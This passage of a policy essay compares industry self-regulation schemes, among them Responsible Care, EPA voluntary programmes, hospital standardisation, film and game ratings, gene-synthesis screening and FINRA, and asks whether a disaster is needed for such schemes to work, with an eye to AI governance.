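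Critics had asked for this reform, and it gave economists a good way to test whether the lack of outside inspection had been the problem. They could compare changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) did this for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions, though a 2013 draft of their study had found a reduction. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010.

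Finding no significant effect doesn't rule one out, particularly for accidents, which are rare. But there is good reason to expect little from these audits. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They don't require its emissions to fall to any particular level, so a plant with such a system could keep its certificate despite high emissions.

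The American Chemistry Council now presents much better figures. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. This is progress if the figures are accurate, but without a comparison with non-members, they don't show what Responsible Care contributed.

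### Against the nuclear industry

Responsible Care differed from INPO in almost every respect.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms covered** | Every nuclear utility | About 1 chemical firm in 12 in 1990, with a third of the plants |
| **Standard** | Performance objectives above the legal minimum | Management practices, with targets left to each firm |
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The firm itself, then outside auditors from 2005 |
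| **Penalty for failing** | Costlier insurance, and a regulator able to close the plant | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 |
| **Competition between members** | Weak | Stronger |

Both INPO and the chemical industry's programme followed disasters, so a disaster alone can't explain why INPO was so much stronger. The size of the disaster doesn't explain it either, since Bhopal was far deadlier.

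King and Lenox favour sanctions as the explanation. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a firm's performance and have no stake in protecting it. The federal regulator filled this role for INPO. Chemical companies also had many regulators, but none filled it for Responsible Care.

Someone who thinks the disaster matters most can reply that Three Mile Island frightened nuclear companies more than Bhopal frightened chemical companies. Three Mile Island was an American plant, and American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades after the accident. Bhopal was on another continent, and people went on buying chemicals. The objection is reasonable, but rivals' share prices fell after Bhopal, which shows that American investors took the threat seriously, and Union Carbide soon had another leak at its plant in Institute,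 West Virginia.

The contrast between accidents and emissions gives some support to the sanctions explanation. After Bhopal, the same companies improved on accidents, which already carried heavy penalties, but not on emissions, which carried light ones. But the memory of Bhopal would also have produced this pattern, because Bhopal was an accident and would have pushed companies to prevent accidents before they worried about routine emissions.

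To settle the matter, researchers would need a case where penalties changed but the background disaster stayed the same. The 2005 reform came close, but it changed the inspections and not the penalties. A better test would be a country where an insurer or regulator began to act on failed Responsible Care audits, by charging those plants more for cover or inspecting them more often. If members' emissions then fell faster than those of similar plants outside the programme, and faster than in countries without the change, sanctions would be the likely reason. If they did not, it would be more plausible that the nuclear industry's self-regulation succeeded because of the fear caused by the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, or because the industry had few companies and they barely competed. Versions of the programme exist in 73 countries, so such a case may already exist.

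## Whether voluntary programmes work without a crisis: the environmental evidence

Responsible Care followed a disaster and had almost no sanctions, so its record can't show whether a disaster or sanctions matter more. Many environmental schemes began without a disaster and offer a comparison. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone ran more than 50 voluntary programmes, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*. Trade associations ran others, and some schemes rely on independent certifiers. If all of them failed, the lack of a crisis might be the reason, but if some worked, it would help to know what they had that the others lacked.

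### Joiners differ from the rest

Firms that join a voluntary programme usually differed from other firms before they joined, as the dirtier plants in Responsible Care did. Such differences can also make a programme look more effective than it is. A company that was already about to replace its old boilers will readily pledge to save energy, and the programme then gets credit for savings that would have happened without it.

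This problem is called self-selection. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF*, written by scientific advisers to an international environmental fund, found that project designs typically ignored it. The advisers could find only 37 studies that had tried to measure what certification programmes achieve.

One remedy is matching, which compares factories that joined a programme with similar factories that did not. Suppose 100 factories join an energy-saving programme and 100 stay out. Of the joiners, 80 are large and 20 are small. Of the others, 20 are large and 80 are small. Large factories are cutting their energy use by 10 percent and small ones by 2 percent, whether or not they join. The average cut is then 8.4 percent among joiners and 3.6 percent among the others, so the programme seems to add almost 5 percentage points to the cut. If researchers compare large joiners only with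 large factories outside, and small with small, the difference disappears, which correctly shows that the programme had no effect.

Matching can't account for differences nobody recorded, such as how keen a factory's managers are on saving energy. The Dow example gets round this with an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to join but has no other effect on the result. A simpler instrumental variable is a random invitation. Suppose an agency invites half of all factories at random, and 40 percent of those invited join, while nobody else does. The invited factories cut their energy use by 6 percent on average and the others by 4 percent. Keen managers should be equally common in both groups, so the programme explains the gap of 2 percentage points. Since only 40 percent of the invited factories joined, joining must have cut their energy use by about 5 points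 on average (2 divided by 0.4). This estimate is wrong if the invitation prompts some factories to save energy without joining.

Even a good comparison of members and non-members can miss a real effect. Firms may join a programme because they expect the government to legislate if it fails, but firms outside it then have the same reason to clean up. Both groups would improve together, and the programme would appear to have no effect.

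### Government programmes

The EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Releases fell by considerably more than that. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, so it counted three years of reductions from before the programme existed. Some of the later reductions were compulsory under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

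Khanna and Damon (1999) found in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* that, after correcting for self-selection, participating chemical firms cut their toxic releases by more than non-participants did, but by less than the programme's goals. In Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, Morgenstern and Pizer summarize seven case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. They report effects of between zero and 28 percent, with 33/50 far ahead of the others. They also mention a later study that excluded two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol and found that participation had led to higher emissions. Much of the reduction credited to 33/50, the best-known success among these programmes, may therefore be due to the treaty.

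If 33/50 did work, publicity was probably the reason. Innes and Sam note that the EPA told companies they would face no extra scrutiny if they stayed out and get no leniency if they joined. Khanna and Damon found that firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid liability and the cost of future rules. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that singled out major polluters, after which the most prominent of them went straight to the EPA and promised to improve. The programme had no founding disaster of its own, but it relied on the federal register of toxic releases, which Congress had created in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster.

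Climate programmes did worse. The EPA's Climate Wise, which began in 1993, asked industrial firms to estimate their emissions, choose ways to reduce them and report on progress. When researchers compared participants with similar firms outside the programme, they found little or no effect on fuel use and a slight increase in electricity use. After two years, they could find no effect.

Another programme, Climate Challenge, was an agreement between the Department of Energy and electric utilities with 71 percent of the country's generating capacity. Its goal was to return the industry's carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. According to NRDC, an environmental campaign group, emissions rose by 20 percent instead, though they might have risen further without the programme. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) found that utilities that joined near the start were more likely to make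 substantive efforts, while late joiners tended to make symbolic ones, so an average across all members could hide the early joiners' efforts.

Companies' own reports are a poor guide to whether voluntary programmes work. Climate Wise members reported their reductions to a federal register. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) explain in *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States* that a company could report on a single project or the whole firm, and could measure its reduction against a hypothetical year. It could therefore report a reduction while its emissions grew. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research by Kim and Lyon which found that companies reported strategically and that the reductions might be only greenwash. Their own study of 33/50 used emissions figures that plants had to report by law.

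### Industry programmes

Most industries never write an environmental code. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted about seven such codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. The oil industry's code followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, but other codes did not follow a disaster. Forestry companies wrote theirs after polls showed that most people thought they managed forests badly, and after a ruling to protect the northern spotted owl had ended logging on about 9 million acres. Textile manufacturers wrote theirs because they wanted to distinguish their products from cheap imports.

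The ski industry adopted its code, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. Rivera (2011) reports in *Is greener whiter* that in the late 1990s the US Forest Service was revising its plans for national forests, and environmentalists favoured a draft that would restrict the growth of ski areas. The industry therefore faced a specific regulatory threat. But its code set no specific performance standards and had no outside inspection or sanctions, according to High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action*.

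*Is Greener Whiter* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) compared western ski areas inside and outside the programme, using environmental grades from a coalition of conservation groups. Participants were more likely than non-participants to get poor grades. According to SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004), the industry objected that the grades left out much of what resorts did for the environment, and Rivera and De Leon replied that no other third-party data existed. The objection weakens the finding only if the grades were biased against participants. They might have been, if larger resorts were more likely both to join and to antagonise conservationists by expanding. Still, the grades are no evidence that the programme raised standards.

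A German pledge shows how a programme can meet its targets without changing much. In 1995, industrial associations promised to reduce fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from its 1987 level by 2005, and they had kept most of their commitments by 2000. Researchers had enough historical data to check only the cement industry, where fuel efficiency had improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades.

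### Who joins when nobody is expelled

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while the cleaner firms tended to join another. Lenox suggests that expulsion explains the difference, because the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of removing members that broke the rules.

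The reasoning resembles an insurer's problem with bad risks. Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to a dirty firm, which can tell a court that it follows accepted industry practice, and $1 million to a clean firm, which is less likely to need the defence. Dues are $500,000. Following the code would cost the dirty firm $5 million and the clean one $400,000. If the association never expels anyone, the dirty firm can pay its dues, ignore the code and come out $2.5 million ahead. The clean firm gains at most $500,000. If the association does expel firms that ignore the code, the dirty firm would lose $2.5 million by joining and following it, so it stays out. The clean firm still gains $100,000. (The numbers are invented.)

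The dirty members also make membership less valuable to everyone else, because outsiders can no longer take it as a sign of good performance. Lenox thinks some small, clean chemical firms may have stayed out of Responsible Care to protect their reputations.

Lenox offers the explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, since the industries differed in many ways besides their readiness to expel members. Expulsion can also improve a programme's membership without improving the industry, because an expelled firm can go on polluting and has little reason to change unless it loses something by being outside.

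Chemical distributors, who store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, had such a reason. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' environmental practices, and each manufacturer did so in its own way. The distributors' association began its own programme in 1991 to replace these audits with a single one. It suspended several members that missed its first self-assessment deadline, in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside company, and it expelled nine members that refused. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 reviews and found three companies that needed to correct their systems and pay for another review.

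Nash concludes that codes may work best when large businesses enforce them on their trading partners. The distributors' programme meets the tests for inspection and sanctions, and it did not follow a disaster among distributors. But she found no studies of whether it reduced pollution. The programme is also indirectly linked to a disaster, because the manufacturers' demands came from Responsible Care, which owed much of its spread to Bhopal.

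### Independent certification

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard published by the International Organization for Standardization, is the most widely adopted voluntary environmental programme in the world. As in Responsible Care after 2005, outside auditors certify a plant's management system, not its emissions level.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, tested whether the ISO 14001 environmental management standard worked despite what they considered weak monitoring and sanctions. Among more than 3,000 plants that the Clean Air Act classed as major sources of pollution, certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each plant's past emissions and legal record, and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification. In a companion study of nearly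 3,700 plants, they found that certified plants also complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

Other researchers are less convinced that environmental management systems reduce pollution. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* lists several, including King, Lenox and Terlaak. Researchers may disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Most plants with such a system never have it certified, and certified plants vary widely in how they apply the standard.

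*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (2024), which combines 103 studies of 23 programmes, gives more support to the idea that a programme's rules matter. It concludes that the rigour of these internal rules determines whether a programme improves its members' environmental performance. Such reviews share the weaknesses of the studies they combine, including any failure to correct for self-selection. But comparing 23 programmes can show whether those with more rigorous rules get better results, which a study of one programme cannot do.

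### Missing crisis or missing sanctions

Denmark's energy agreements are the most useful case for judging whether outside audits can make a voluntary programme work without a crisis. From 1996, Denmark taxed industry's energy use but refunded almost the whole tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement to become more efficient. Each firm had to complete a verified energy audit and, within three years, carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. A firm that broke the agreement had to repay the full refund. Researchers estimated that the agreements reduced emissions by 2 to 8 percent, though the higher figure came from a study of only a few firms.

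| | Founding disaster | Who checks | Penalty for failing | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sustainable Slopes** | None | Nobody outside the industry | None | Members got worse grades than non-members |
| **Climate Wise** | None | The firm itself | None | Little or none, and none after two years |
| **ISO 14001** | None | Outside certifiers | Weak | Larger emissions cuts than at uncertified plants, though researchers disagree |
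| **Danish agreements** | None | Verified energy audits | Repaying the tax refund | 2 to 8 percent |
| **Responsible Care from 2005** | Bhopal | Outside auditors | Expulsion | No significant effect on emissions or accidents |

The Danish agreements and ISO 14001 are evidence that a programme can reduce pollution without a founding disaster. Responsible Care followed a disaster and eventually added auditors, yet researchers could not detect any effect from the auditing. The lack of a crisis is therefore a poor explanation for why so many voluntary programmes fail. Weak inspection and penalties explain it better, although five schemes with different goals are not enough to prove this, and the Danish penalty came from a government rather than from other firms.

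But stronger penalties did not produce large improvements either. Morgenstern and Pizer found that the energy and climate schemes with the strongest incentives had the largest effects, but only by a small margin. All of the schemes reduced emissions by less than 10 percent, and the typical reduction was about 5 percent. Incentives had more effect on how many firms joined. Britain's agreements, part of a package that included an energy tax, covered virtually all eligible sites, about 12,000. Energy may also be an unusually hard test, because using less of it saves money, so firms have often already made the easy cuts.

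The modest results probably have as much to do with what the schemes demanded as with how they were enforced. Danish firms only had to make improvements that would soon pay for themselves, so even perfect enforcement could not have achieved much more. Stricter demands tend to put firms off. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs* that rigorous standards make a programme more effective and legitimate, but also more expensive to join. A government can compensate with rewards, but Coglianese and Nash argue in *Government Clubs* that the EPA could not offer much because rewarding businesses it is supposed to regulate is politically risky. They expect few firms to join any voluntary programme that requires more than trivial effort.

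One argument that a disaster is necessary is that frightened firms will accept demands they would otherwise refuse. Nuclear power after Three Mile Island supports this, but chemical companies were also frightened after Bhopal and still chose a code that let each of them set its own targets. Steadier pressure, without a disaster, may also persuade firms to accept more. Coglianese and Nash (2016) find in *Motivating Without Mandates* that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on strong community pressure and the threat of regulation, though even these programmes usually have small effects.

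## Self-regulation that grew without a disaster

The environmental programmes required so little of firms that their small effects can't show whether an industry would accept strict rules without a disaster. Hospitals, film studios, video-game makers, companies that make DNA to order and stockbrokers are better test cases because they all let someone else check their work. The stockbrokers' case needs the most careful interpretation because their modern system followed the stock market crash of 1929.

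### Hospitals

The American College of Surgeons, a professional body, began a programme to raise hospital standards in 1917 because it wanted to admit only well-trained surgeons. According to its *Yearbook* for 1918, the College couldn't judge a surgeon's training without accurate information about hospitals. In its plans from 1916, the College asked whether a hospital's laboratory was competent and reported its findings fearlessly. An honest laboratory could show, for example, that a surgeon had removed a healthy organ.

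Only 89 of the 692 hospitals with at least 100 beds met the American College of Surgeons' simple standard. Some of the country's most prestigious hospitals failed. The College's director announced the totals in New York in 1919, but the names never became public. According to a College timeline, the list was burned at midnight in the furnace of the Waldorf Astoria hotel to keep it from newspaper reporters. That December the College's regents adopted a written "Minimum Standard".

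No accident or public scandal started this programme, and the College prevented a scandal by burning the list. The state also had little part in it. The College could not fine or close a hospital, but it could leave one off its approved list, which mattered because hospitals needed surgeons to bring in patients.

About ten years later, Time reported that 70 percent of inspected hospitals (1,919 of 2,761) were on the approved list, up from about 12 percent. Deaths had fallen from 70–90 per 1,000 hospital patients to 20–30. Deaths after major operations had fallen from 18 in 100 to 3 or fewer.

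The College can't take credit for all of that. Time also mentions better anaesthetics, the baseline year of 1918 fell during the great influenza pandemic, and nobody compared approved hospitals with similar unapproved ones. But inspection very likely made some difference, since so many hospitals started below a basic standard and then met it.

Hospital standardization comes close to refuting the claim that serious self-regulation needs a disaster. The program set demanding standards, sent inspectors, and withheld approval from hospitals that failed, and a large improvement followed. It falls short of a refutation because the rules were set by a profession that hospitals depended on, not by the hospitals themselves. But this makes the case more useful, since it suggests that an industry's skilled workers can supply pressure that its owners would not.

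### Films and video games

Film studios faced censorship almost from the start. Chicago set up a censorship board in 1907, and several states and some 90 towns and cities followed, according to American Heritage. The studios founded a trade association under Will Hays mainly to head off more censorship. They adopted a moral code in 1930, but their compliance soon slipped.

Early in 1934, American Catholics organized the Legion of Decency, whose supporters signed pledges to avoid immoral films. Variety, the industry's newspaper, warned that half of the country's 20 million Catholics might join. Reason reports that the campaign cut ticket sales from Boston to Los Angeles, and that the federal government posed an even more serious threat.

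On 1 July 1934 the studios put a stricter Production Code into force under Joseph Breen. His office reviewed films before release, and the association could now penalize studios that ignored its decisions. A studio that disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the presidents of the association's member companies, according to *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a federal study. Most of those presidents ran rival companies. The same study credits the new code with defeating a renewed attempt to write censorship into law.

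Historians disagree about how much the boycott mattered. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, distrusts the familiar story that Breen and the Catholics rescued a sinful Hollywood, and thinks economic motives mattered more. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, describes Breen's office as a business tool for keeping order in Hollywood and keeping the government out. On either account, the studios accepted strict rules to protect their income, even though there had been no disaster.

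The Production Code passes the tests for demands, inspection and sanctions, but it can't pass the one for results, because nobody knew how to measure the moral harm that films were thought to cause. It also shows that strict self-regulation isn't always good for the public, since the Code kept adults from seeing films that many would have enjoyed.

Sixty years later, video-game makers responded to a threat from two senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl. Sega already rated its own games and Nintendo censored the games on its consoles, but the industry had no common system. At a hearing in December 1993 the senators complained about violent games, and Kohl warned, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will," according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The senators also proposed a law. Twelve large manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, then formed a trade association, which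 created a rating board in 1994.

The threat probably did more to speed up the ratings than to prompt them. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* finds that parts of the industry had been working on a common system for months before the hearing. The companies cooperated even though they disliked each other intensely. *Content Rated By* (Harris, 2019), an oral history that the rating board commissioned, recounts that in April 1994 Nintendo's American chairman issued a press release with a poem aimed at the president of Sega's American business.

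But ratings required little of the industry. Lieberman had told it to "stop producing the worst of this junk", while a rating only informs parents of a game's contents. The board's best-known result is that after 20 years, 85 percent of American parents said they knew about the ratings, according to GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group*. That figure measures how well the board advertised the ratings, not whether children played fewer violent games.

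### DNA made to order

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences customers send. Short pieces can arrive within a day and gene-length pieces in about a week. Researchers use the DNA for ordinary biology, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. Gene synthesis is the only one of the five industries where a single failure could kill as many people as Bhopal did, or more.

In 2006 a newspaper reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The fragment was harmless, but nobody had stopped the order. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that all suppliers screen orders in the same way. The government was already worried about biological attacks because anthrax letters had killed five Americans in 2001, but that attack had not involved made-to-order DNA.

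The companies' early efforts were fragile. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an industry group that arranged in 2007 for companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI, then faded because it relied on volunteers. Five German companies formed another association, whose members agreed not to compete over biosecurity. The association published a code of conduct on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later, five large suppliers calling themselves the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) released a rival code.

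Under the consortium's protocol, a company compares the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. It also checks who the customer is, keeps records, and refuses or reports suspicious orders. The consortium had 23 members by 2022.

The founders were already doing most of what the protocol required. The IGSC (2010) told a presidential commission that its members were screening both sequences and customers even before the 2006 recommendation. A common protocol may still have helped by setting a standard for companies that joined later and by making it harder for anyone to stop screening to save money.

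Inspection is weaker. A company must demonstrate its screening to join, but the consortium requires no retesting afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, an American association of bioengineering researchers. A member could therefore let its screening lapse and keep the benefit of membership. The consortium also cannot punish suppliers outside it, and a customer refused by every member can try one of them.

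The government was involved, but mostly as an adviser. The US health department issued voluntary screening recommendations in 2010, a year after the consortium's protocol.

Nobody can measure whether the screening has prevented an attack, because attacks with made-to-order DNA were unknown before it began. Researchers could test the screening itself by sending companies disguised orders for dangerous sequences and counting how many get through. If consortium members caught many more than other companies did, that would suggest membership improves screening, though some of the difference might exist because careful companies are more likely to join.

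### Brokers before and after the crash

American stockbrokers have regulated themselves since the 1790s, when traders in New York and Philadelphia agreed on rules of conduct. For much of that time they did it badly. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, a congressional inquiry in 1912 found that officials of the New York Stock Exchange had known about price manipulation and done nothing. By the 1920s, groups of traders routinely formed "stock pools", trading a share among themselves until its price rose, then selling it to outsiders who had followed them in. The exchange's president said there was little he could do, and he was right, because the traders who dominated its governing committee regarded pools as part of the job.

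The crash of 1929 and the Depression ruined investors and discredited the exchange, so they count as a disaster both by the losses they caused and by what people said at the time. Yet the exchange did little in response. It required more disclosure from listed companies but refused President Hoover's request to ban stock pools.

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and made the exchanges answer to it. The New York exchange did not reform its governance until 1938, after months of pressure from SEC chairman William O. Douglas. That March, it expelled its former president, Richard Whitney, for embezzlement and adopted a new constitution a few hours later. Traflet's *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* treats the years from 1929 to 1938 as one long crisis that Whitney and his allies made worse by handling it clumsily.

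Many brokers and dealers traded outside the exchanges. They had formed an association in 1912, but it had no enforcement power, and many members preferred it that way. In 1933 Roosevelt's recovery programme gave industry codes the force of law. The Supreme Court struck the programme down in 1935, but a dealers' committee kept meeting and helped the SEC draft a replacement. This became the Maloney Act of 1938, which let an association of dealers register with the SEC and discipline its own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year.

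Firms had a strong reason to join because the act let members deal with one another at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail. A firm that stayed out to avoid the rules lost money on its trades. The SEC Historical Society calls this a government-approved cartel, but the SEC limited how far members could exploit it. In 1942 it rejected a minimum capital rule meant to exclude less reputable firms, because the act required the association to be inclusive. In 1945 it ruled that the association had no authority to enforce minimum price agreements.

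Broker self-regulation is therefore a poor counterexample to the disaster view. It existed long before the crash, but the early version failed the tests for inspection and sanctions. The version that passed them required a law, which Congress enacted because of the crash. Defenders of the disaster view can reasonably cite this case as support, though the exchange's refusal to ban stock pools is also evidence that a disaster alone was not enough.

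### FINRA's powers and money

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. About 180 firms had been subject to both regulators. The merger was meant to improve efficiency and took place before the worst of the financial crisis.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Some of FINRA's strength comes from features that a voluntary body would lack. A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, and its staff must pass FINRA's examinations before they can work. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Until then, firms could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, and about 600 did.

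Those 600 firms offered a rare chance to compare self-regulation with government regulation of the same business. But according to Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, the SEC ended direct supervision because it used the agency's resources inefficiently. That decision is not evidence that investors did better with firms that belonged to the association.

FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects firms against them and also enforces federal securities law. It can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm, order it to repay customers, and ban a person from the industry for life. Most cases settle. A professional hearing officer and two people from the industry decide each contested case, and the losing side can appeal to a council with equal numbers of public and industry members, then to the SEC.

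FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It carried out 970 planned, risk-based inspections, about three for every ten firms, and worked on more than 6,500 inspections or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It banned 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police.

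The industry pays for FINRA, whose operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion. Regulatory fees, which rise with trading volumes and firms' income, provided 60 percent. Another 23 percent came from charges for services such as examinations, and 17 percent from work for exchanges and other regulators. The board must approve each use of fines, such as educating investors, so FINRA can't simply spend them on running costs and is less tempted to fine firms for the money.

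In 2025 the board also returned $150 million to member firms. FINRA aims to break even over time and had earned more than it expected, so the rebate doesn't prove that it was skimping on oversight. But FINRA regulates the firms that received the money, and a public regulator would not normally have to keep those firms happy with its fees.

### Who supervises FINRA

The SEC can approve, reject or rewrite FINRA's rules, overturn its punishments and inspect its operations. It has used these powers forcefully at least once. In 1996 it censured the NASD for failing to stop dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market the association owned, from coordinating prices and harassing dealers who refused to go along. The SEC found that those dealers had too much influence over their own regulator, and it made the association give public members a larger role.

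By 2014 FINRA's board had 13 public members, 10 from the industry and its chief executive. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that a body with such a board is no longer self-regulatory. She also thinks nobody holds FINRA to account very effectively, because the SEC's commissioners leave most decisions about its rules to staff and see few of its disciplinary cases. If she is right about the board, the industry has given up most of its control over the body that AI developers take as their model of self-regulation.

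The public can't check how strict the SEC's inspectors are in their day-to-day supervision of FINRA, just as it can't check how strict INPO's are. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) counted 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes that the SEC began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, but the public version leaves out what they found because the SEC considers it sensitive. GAO had found in 2021 that the SEC lacked good measures of what its reviews achieved, and the SEC has since introduced some.

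### Where FINRA has failed

The worst failure involved Bernard Madoff, who for years paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Irwin (2012) points out in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* that neither the SEC nor FINRA acted on the scheme until after he confessed in 2008. FINRA doesn't oversee investment advisers, which limited what it could examine, but Madoff also ran a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. The government's failure is at least as embarrassing, so the case is better evidence of how hard fraud is to detect than of who should look for it.

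Critics also say that FINRA is too gentle with large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Suppose a hypothetical firm saves $3 million a year by neglecting the rules and expects a $10 million fine every five years. The fines cost it an average of $2 million a year, so it still comes out $1 million a year ahead. FINRA's fines for the whole industry totaled $74.2 million in 2025.

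FINRA has been slow to use one of its newer powers. It can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors, but in the first year it applied the label to nobody. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved one. (SLCG advises law firms on securities cases and so has an interest in finding bad brokers.)

FINRA's disciplinary cases fell 22 percent in 2025, to 431, after a decade of decline, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The total penalties it imposed rose 77 percent that year, to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). These totals could mean either that FINRA is concentrating on serious cases or that it is overlooking minor ones.

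A public majority on the board may not solve the problem of influence. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) raise a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities. They also think FINRA would be difficult to copy because there is no settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. FINRA's inspectors can at least compare a firm's records with a rulebook.

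Despite these failures, FINRA clearly passes the tests for demands, inspection and sanctions. It doesn't clearly pass the test for results, because every brokerage must belong and researchers have no similar firms outside it for comparison, just as they have no nuclear utilities outside INPO.

### What a threat can replace

| | What set it off | Demands | Inspection | Sanctions | Measured results |
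|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | Surgeons' need to judge training | High: 603 of 692 hospitals failed | By the surgeons' college | Loss of approval | Far fewer deaths, but no comparison group |
| **Films** | Boycott and threat of censorship | High | Before release | Penalties from the studios' association | Harm not measurable |
| **Video games** | Senate hearings and a bill | Low: a label | By a rating board | Few | Parents know the ratings |
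| **Gene synthesis** | Fear of misuse and government advice | Low for the founders | Once, on joining | Weak | None |
| **Brokers** | The 1929 crash, then laws | High | Regular | Fines, bans and expulsion | No comparison group |

An organized threat can have some of the same effects as a disaster. The film studios neglected their moral code for four years, then enforced a stricter one within months of losing customers. Nintendo and Sega agreed on common ratings when Congress threatened to write its own. In both industries the threat affected every company at once, as the Three Mile Island accident affected every nuclear utility.

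But anyone could see what was wrong with a film by watching it, and the senators could watch a violent game for themselves. Films and video games therefore don't test the narrower claim that an industry needs a disaster if outsiders can't see the danger.

Hospital self-regulation developed without a disaster to show patients the difference between a good operating theatre and a bad one. Patients in 1917 could not tell them apart, but surgeons could, and hospitals depended on surgeons. The closest equivalent in frontier AI would be researchers who refused to work for a developer that failed an inspection, or large customers who refused to buy from it.

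Even so, hospital deaths came one at a time, and no single bad hospital could have destroyed the others' business. Among the five industries, only gene synthesis involved a catastrophic physical risk, and its self-regulation is among the weakest. Asilomar dealt with a risk that scientists then thought might be catastrophic, but its lasting rules relied on a government funder. The airlines had recently had crashes. None of these cases is a counterexample to the claim that an industry with a catastrophic physical risk needs a disaster before its firms will inspect and punish one another.

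The claim that effective self-regulation needs a founding disaster survives partly because so few industries could provide a counterexample. Gene synthesis may be weakly regulated because it has had no disaster, or because nobody with power over the companies has insisted on regular tests. If governments or large customers bought only from suppliers that passed such tests, and the companies then caught more dangerous orders than before, the earlier lack of a testing requirement would explain the weak regulation better than the lack of a disaster.

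## Why repeated incidents have not produced such a body in cybersecurity

Gene-synthesis companies have had no disaster and regulate themselves only weakly. Cybersecurity fits the disaster view less well, because companies have suffered repeated expensive failures and still have no body like INPO to inspect them. A disaster is therefore probably not enough to produce one.

### Five expensive failures

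| Incident | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **NotPetya, 2017** | A Russian military attack on Ukraine spread and disabled computers worldwide, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| **SolarWinds, 2020** | Russian intelligence got into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies that used one firm's software | No reliable total |
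| **Colonial Pipeline, 2021** | Criminals caused a five-day shutdown of a pipeline that carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | A $4.4 million ransom, plus fuel shortages |
| **Change Healthcare, 2024** | Criminals disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies for weeks and exposed the data of about 190 million people | About $3 billion to the company's owner |
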